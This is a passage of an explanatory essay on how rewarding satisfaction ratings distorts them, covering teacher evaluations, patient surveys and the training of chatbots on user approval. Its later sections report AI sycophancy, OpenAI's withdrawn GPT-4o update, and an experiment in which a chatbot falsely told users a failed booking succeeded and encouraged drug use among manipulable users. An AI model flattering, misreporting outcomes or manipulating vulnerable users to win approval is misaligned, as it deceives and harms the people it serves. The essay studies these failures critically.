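Stutzer would use satisfaction data to diagnose problems and compare possible remedies, not as a performance target. He hopes people will keep answering truthfully if their answers are only one of several inputs to a decision. He also objects that a government maximising an index reduces citizens to "metric stations" who supply numbers but have no say. In a field experiment in 49 Indonesian villages, some villages chose development projects by direct vote and others left the choice to representatives. The projects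 differed little, but villagers who had voted were much more satisfied with the choice. They may have valued having a say, or been reluctant to criticise their own decision.

It is hard to use happiness figures for diagnosis without also making them targets. Frey and Stutzer want regional figures so that voters can compare one government with another, but for a local politician who expects that comparison, the figures are a target. Similarly, if a ministry always sends money to the regions with the lowest scores, people will learn that low scores bring money.

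A ministry can weaken that lesson by investigating low scores. Suppose the nurse's region reports unusually low satisfaction, and the ministry sends inspectors to find out why. If they find damp flats, the ministry pays for repairs and judges the work by whether the flats are dry. If residents gave falsely low answers in the hope of a grant, they get an inspection but no money. Investigating costs more than using a formula, and it can miss less visible problems, such as loneliness, for which the residents' own answers may be the only evidence.

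## What has happened where satisfaction scores were rewarded?

Universities, hospitals and AI companies reward satisfaction scores more directly than governments do. A lecturer's promotion can depend on student ratings, and a company can train its chatbot to give answers that users rate highly. Researchers can sometimes check the ratings against a separate outcome, such as how students do in later courses.

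A poor match does not prove that the reward spoiled the ratings. If patients have always given their highest scores to the doctors who prescribe most freely, paying doctors by those scores would be a mistake, but the scores were misleading before payments began. To blame the reward, we would need to see the match weaken after payments began, or find a weaker match where more money is at stake, and few studies can show either.

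### Teachers and the next course

It is hard to tell whether students rate good teachers highly, because good students often choose good teachers. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random. Introductory calculus professors there used the same syllabus and exams, and each marked one exam question for all students, so nobody could help his own class by marking generously. The students then took compulsory courses that built on calculus, such as engineering.

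Students gave higher ratings to professors whose classes did well in calculus, and lower ratings to those whose classes did well afterwards. In Carrell and West's rankings of the professors, ratings correlated at 0.36 with calculus results and −0.31 with later results. The professor who ranked last on later results ranked sixth on ratings. Professors saw the exam in advance, and Carrell and West suggest that the less experienced ones taught to the exam, while the more experienced ones gave students a deeper understanding.

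The negative correlation is less certain than it looks. Professors' rankings for their effect on calculus results and for their effect on later results correlated at −0.68. But the variances that Carrell and West estimated imply a correlation of only about −0.15, and they could not distinguish the underlying relationship from zero. In an earlier version of the study, which covered all subjects, they made the weaker claim that ratings are "poor predictors" of later achievement. It is safer to conclude that ratings reveal little about lasting learning than that the worst teachers get the best ratings.

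Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014), in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, also found a negative relationship at Bocconi University in Milan, which randomly assigned students who entered in 1998 to classes. In a 2011 draft, they estimated that a teacher one standard deviation better at raising later grades received ratings about half a standard deviation lower, which would move a teacher from the middle of the ranking to the 31st percentile. Teachers whose students did well in the teacher's own exam received higher ratings, even though the students rated them before taking it.

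Their explanation is that students rate how the course has gone for them so far, including how hard they had to work. In an invented example, a demanding teacher gives every student 6 points of benefit and an easy teacher gives 3, but weaker students find the work much harder.

| | Demanding teacher | Easy teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Strong student | 6 − 1 = 5 | 3 − 0 = 3 |
| Weak student | 6 − 5 = 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 |

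If fewer than a third of the class are strong students, the easy teacher gets the higher average. The Bocconi data fit this account, since ratings agreed better with teachers' effectiveness in classes that had more strong students. Students also gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days, although the weather can't have changed how well someone had taught all term. Large surveys of life satisfaction have found little sign that weather affects answers, so it may matter more when people rate something less important to them.

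If this explanation is right, students report their experience accurately, and the university is wrong to read their answers as a measure of learning. The students may even be right about their own welfare. Braga and colleagues estimated that having the best teacher instead of the worst in one course raised starting pay by only €160 to €200 a year, so a weak student could reasonably prefer the easier term.

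According to the public radio station WUTC (2014), Pellizzari has argued that ratings may encourage bad teaching as well as reward it. Neither study tests this, because neither compares teachers who needed good ratings with teachers who didn't. They show that ratings were an imperfect proxy for good teaching, but not that rewarding good ratings made the proxy worse. Grade inflation would be better evidence that teachers felt pressure to earn good ratings. Braga and colleagues cite several studies in which teachers who gave higher grades received better ratings, even when their students had learned no more. That gives teachers a reason to grade generously, but grades can also rise for other reasons.

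### Satisfied patients

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) is the best-known warning about patient satisfaction. The researchers took patients' ratings of their care from a national survey of 51,946 American adults and examined their medical costs a year later. The most satisfied quarter had 12 per cent higher odds of a hospital admission and cost 9 per cent more than the least satisfied quarter, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors. The researchers also had mortality data for more than 36,000 of these people. About 3.8 per cent died, and the most satisfied had a 26 per cent higher risk of death than the least satisfied.

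Fenton suggested in Medical Economics that satisfied patients may receive more unnecessary care, which pleases them but exposes them to extra risks. For example, a doctor who orders a scan because a patient asks for it may get a better rating, and the scan may lead to an operation the patient didn't need.

Sick people may see their doctors more often and come to like them, which could explain why more of the satisfied patients died. The researchers adjusted for chronic diseases, self-rated health and earlier medical costs, but a survey can't record everything that makes someone frail. Suppose satisfaction has no effect on survival, and that 20 per cent of patients with frailty the survey missed die, compared with 2 per cent of the others. If 8 per cent of the least satisfied patients and 13 per cent of the most satisfied are frail in this way, about 3.4 per cent of the first group and 4.3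 per cent of the second will die, which accounts for the whole 26 per cent difference.

Critics also cited studies in which satisfied patients did better, including some in which fewer of them died in hospital. PCC, an American primary-care organisation, reports that Fenton and colleagues responded with an analysis that excluded the sickest 5 per cent of patients. Excluding people in poor health and those with three or more chronic diseases also made little difference to the results for admissions and costs. This makes obvious illness a less likely explanation of the higher costs. The link with deaths is harder to interpret, because a fairly small number of frail people could account for it.

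The conflicting studies may both be right. A hospital patient can tell whether the nurses come when he calls and whether anyone explains his medicines, and both could affect his survival. He usually can't tell whether he needed a scan. His rating would then measure attentive nursing well but medical judgement poorly.

All of Fenton's data came from before 2012, when Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, began to base hospital payments partly on patient surveys. The study therefore can't show that those payments corrupted the ratings. If satisfaction did lead to harmful care, it was already a poor proxy before those payments began.

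### Paying for pain relief

Medicare's survey asked patients how often staff had controlled their pain well and done everything they could to help with it. Many doctors feared that this would reward hospitals for handing out opioids, at a time when addiction to these drugs was killing tens of thousands of Americans a year. Suppose a patient on our nurse's surgical ward demands a stronger drug than he needs. Refusing him may lower the hospital's score, but if she gives in, he may become addicted after he has already reported being satisfied.

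The programme tied very little money directly to pain ratings. In 2017 it put about 2 per cent of a hospital's inpatient payments at stake. Patient surveys determined a quarter of the total score, and pain was one of eight topics in the survey. If the topics counted equally, only about 0.06 per cent of payments depended on pain ratings. But a hospital manager could make the incentive much stronger by publishing each doctor's scores or tying a bonus to them.

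Medicare's administrators announced in 2016 that they would remove the pain questions from the payment formula. They said they knew of no scientific study linking the pain scores to opioid prescribing, but wanted to remove any pressure doctors might feel. Defenders of the questions argued that hospitals had neglected pain for years, and that asking patients was the only way to find out whether treatment worked. They were right that doctors can't measure pain without asking, but this supports keeping the questions, as Medicare at first did, more than it supports tying payment to the answers. The dispute shows how a reward could spoil an honest rating, but it isn't evidence that the Medicare payments did so.

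### How a rating trains an assistant

A lecturer who wants better ratings has to guess what students will like, but an AI company can automate the search. Users can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a chatbot's replies. The company uses many of these clicks to score new replies, then adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. It repeats this many times, so small preferences among users can add up to a large change in the chatbot's behavior.

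The danger is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they like to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Suppose our nurse has quarrelled with her sister and asks a chatbot whether she was in the wrong. A candid reply scores 8 on the company's main measure of quality and 5 for user approval. A flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If the company gives user approval a weight of w, training favours the flattering reply when

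6 + 9w > 8 + 5w, so w > 0.5.

Below that weight the main measure keeps flattery in check. Above it, the same users with the same tastes produce a flatterer.

*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue about AI training, describes how raters mark down the misleading replies they notice but reward the ones they believe, so training keeps the convincing deceptions. One participant argues that small errors across all ratings do little harm, but that large errors in particular situations are dangerous because training will steer the chatbot toward those situations. The other objects that raters also reward many good replies, so the chatbot should learn some of what people want as well as what fools them.

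### The update OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main training signal, which had been restraining sycophancy.

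Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who had the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the good results, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The trial was a weak check because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the training, and users who enjoy flattery in one will probably enjoy it in the other. None of the company's standard pre-release tests measured sycophancy.

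This is probably a case of a proxy failing once training relied on it more heavily. Thumbs-down clicks had been useful because they usually meant that something had gone wrong, and the trouble followed when OpenAI gave user reactions more influence over training. But the company changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and called its explanation an early assessment. It has not published an experiment that separates the effect of the clicks from the effects of the other changes. User feedback also helped expose the problem once the update reached everyone. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

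### Simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) report the experiment that OpenAI's account lacks, though not with real users. They trained a small chatbot to win approval from users simulated by other AI models, and measured its behaviour before and after to see what the training changed.

In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system failed. Users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it. After training, the chatbot often told them the booking had succeeded or tried to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, users asked for support in doing something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged them. The chatbot gave mostly safe advice at first, but within a few rounds of training it began encouraging them.

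The researchers then made only 2 per cent of users easy to manipulate. The chatbot learned to recognise them from hints in their self-descriptions, and encouraged their harmful plans while giving everyone else good advice. Training would favour this because it raises approval. Suppose 98 users in 100 approve of sound advice and the other two approve only of encouragement. Giving everyone sound advice pleases 98 people, but giving each user the response they prefer pleases all 100. A company that tracked average approval would see it rise from 98 to 100 per cent and conclude that the product had improved.

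Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training did little to reduce the harm, but it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Filtering out bad conversations with another AI model worked better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. When the researchers had the trained chatbots write out their reasoning, much of it justified whatever training had rewarded. Williams and colleagues called this motivated reasoning, although a chatbot can write such text without having a motive in the way a person does.

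This is the clearest evidence of a proxy failing when it is rewarded, because only the training changed. It is weaker evidence of how often real products fail, since the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and both the chatbot and the training method are now old. The researchers argue that the result matters if a few real users would respond the same way.

### Advice that people like

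Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested how people respond to flattering advice. They first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other members had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models said the poster was not at fault in 51 per cent of cases.

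In an experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with one of two versions of a chatbot. The researchers had told one version to treat the user's actions as reasonable and the other to treat them as unreasonable. After eight rounds, people who had talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the quality of its replies 9 per cent higher and their likelihood of using it again 13 per cent higher.

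Both chatbots in the experiment had instructions to take a side, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Perhaps the agreeable chatbot left people's opinions mostly unchanged, while the critical one made them contrite. The researchers had also asked people to recall ambiguous quarrels, so some people may have been in the right. Participants reported only what they intended to do, not whether they later apologised.

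Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Science* with three experiments and 2,405 participants, and again found that one conversation was enough to make people less willing to take responsibility. Their study shows that people already rate flattering responses more highly, so a company that trains a model on those ratings without other safeguards should expect more flattery. The researchers didn't train a model on the ratings themselves, so the study doesn't show that ratings become a worse measure when used this way.

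Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has found a similar pattern in ordinary use. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used automated tools to search about 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude might be undermining a user's judgement, for example by confirming a belief that others were persecuting him. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common when people discussed relationships. Users gave a thumbs-up to potentially harmful conversations more often than to others.

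The pattern changed when people seemed to have already acted on the chatbot's advice. Approval was lower than usual among those who had let it make decisions or moral judgements for them, and some of them said they regretted it. But people who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave favourable ratings. The study can't show that the advice caused the later ratings, and few users rate their conversations at all. But it suggests that a rating given later is more useful only if the rater has discovered the mistake by then.

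### Is the flattered user deceiving herself?

When the nurse gives the flattering reply a high rating, she may enjoy it, as people enjoy compliments they don't believe. She may trust the chatbot and take its reply as honest evidence that she was right. Or she may be deceiving herself, in which case she would have questioned an equally weak argument for her sister's side. These explanations predict different results.

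| Why she likes the reply | Does her view of the quarrel change? | What if the quarrel is a stranger's? | What if she learns that the chatbot agrees with everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | No | She has little to enjoy | She may still enjoy it |
| Trust | Yes | Her view changes about as much | Most of the effect disappears |
| Self-deception | Yes | Her view changes less | Part of the effect remains |

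People's views did change in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, so enjoyment can't be the whole explanation. Another of their experiments favours trust as the cause. In it, 804 people imagined themselves as a person in a quarrel they had only read about, then read a single reply. Flattering replies raised their ratings of how much that person was in the right by about two points, twice the effect found in conversations about people's own quarrels. If wishful thinking were the main cause, we would expect the effect to be larger when people judged their own conduct.

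This comparison is only suggestive. People know only a few paragraphs about an imaginary quarrel, so one reply can easily sway them, but they know a lot about their own quarrels and may have made up their minds years ago. Participants also called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one. They may have honestly trusted it, but people who want to believe they were right also have a reason to think the chatbot was fair.

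A better experiment would show the same flattering reply to the person it supports and to someone with no stake in the quarrel. Both would then estimate how many members of an impartial panel would side with the person the reply supports, and earn money for accuracy, as people did in the Munich study of self-deception. A third group would read a neutral summary. If flattery raised the estimates of the people it supported more than those of the outsiders, the likely reason would be that they wanted to be right. The researchers could then tell everyone that the chatbot always agrees with its user and see who changed their minds.

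An on-screen warning might be enough if users are too trusting, and Cheng and colleagues suggest testing such warnings. But if users are deceiving themselves, many will decide that the warning applies to other people.

### Where ratings have helped

None of this shows that companies or hospitals should stop asking people what they think. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) trained an early version of the technology behind ChatGPT on the judgements of paid raters. On tasks where the model was supposed to use only the text provided, it made things up in 21 per cent of its replies, compared with 41 per cent for the earlier GPT-3. In this case an independent measure improved along with the ratings. The raters were told to value truthfulness and could check each reply against the text, so they could notice many of the inventions.

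In the other cases too, ratings are useful for things people can judge at the time, such as whether a nurse was kind or whether they could hear a lecturer. Ratings become unreliable when people can't see what matters, as with the failed booking, or when the benefit comes later, as with calculus.

### Asking later, or asking someone who knows more

If people rate too early, the simplest remedy is to ask them later. A university could ask students about their calculus teacher after they have taken engineering, and a chatbot could ask the nurse a month later whether its advice about her sister had helped. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

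A company that trains its models every few weeks can't always wait for the outcome. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues showed raters a simulated outcome before asking for their ratings. In an online shopping test, people who used the resulting assistant achieved their goals more often and were more satisfied than people whose assistant had learned from immediate ratings. But shopping outcomes are easy to simulate, because a product either has the feature a customer wanted or it doesn't. Nobody can simulate with the same confidence how the nurse and her sister will get on over the next ten years.

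Waiting also gives people time to justify what they did. If the nurse takes the flattering advice and stops speaking to her sister, she may say a year later that the advice was excellent, because otherwise she would have to admit that she lost her sister for nothing. Waiting works best for mistakes that people can't avoid noticing.

The other remedy is to ask people who know more. Bocconi could give extra weight to the ratings of high-ability students, but teachers would then have a reason to neglect everyone else. A better approach is to give ordinary raters the information they lack. Users who could see that the booking had failed would have no reason to reward a chatbot for saying it had succeeded. OpenAI has also promised to take its expert testers' doubts more seriously, and to hold back a release when the testers find a problem, even if users like the new version.

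*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should judge a general-purpose assistant by standards for a good assistant that the people it affects have agreed on, instead of by how well it satisfies each user's preferences. We already judge some professionals this way. A doctor who refuses an unnecessary prescription may disappoint her patient and still have done her job well. User ratings would still help to detect rudeness or confusion, but a flattering answer would count as a fault even if the user loved it.

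The standards are hard to agree on and hard to apply. Someone must decide whether a good assistant would have told the nurse to apologise, and that person knows much less about the nurse's sister than the nurse does.
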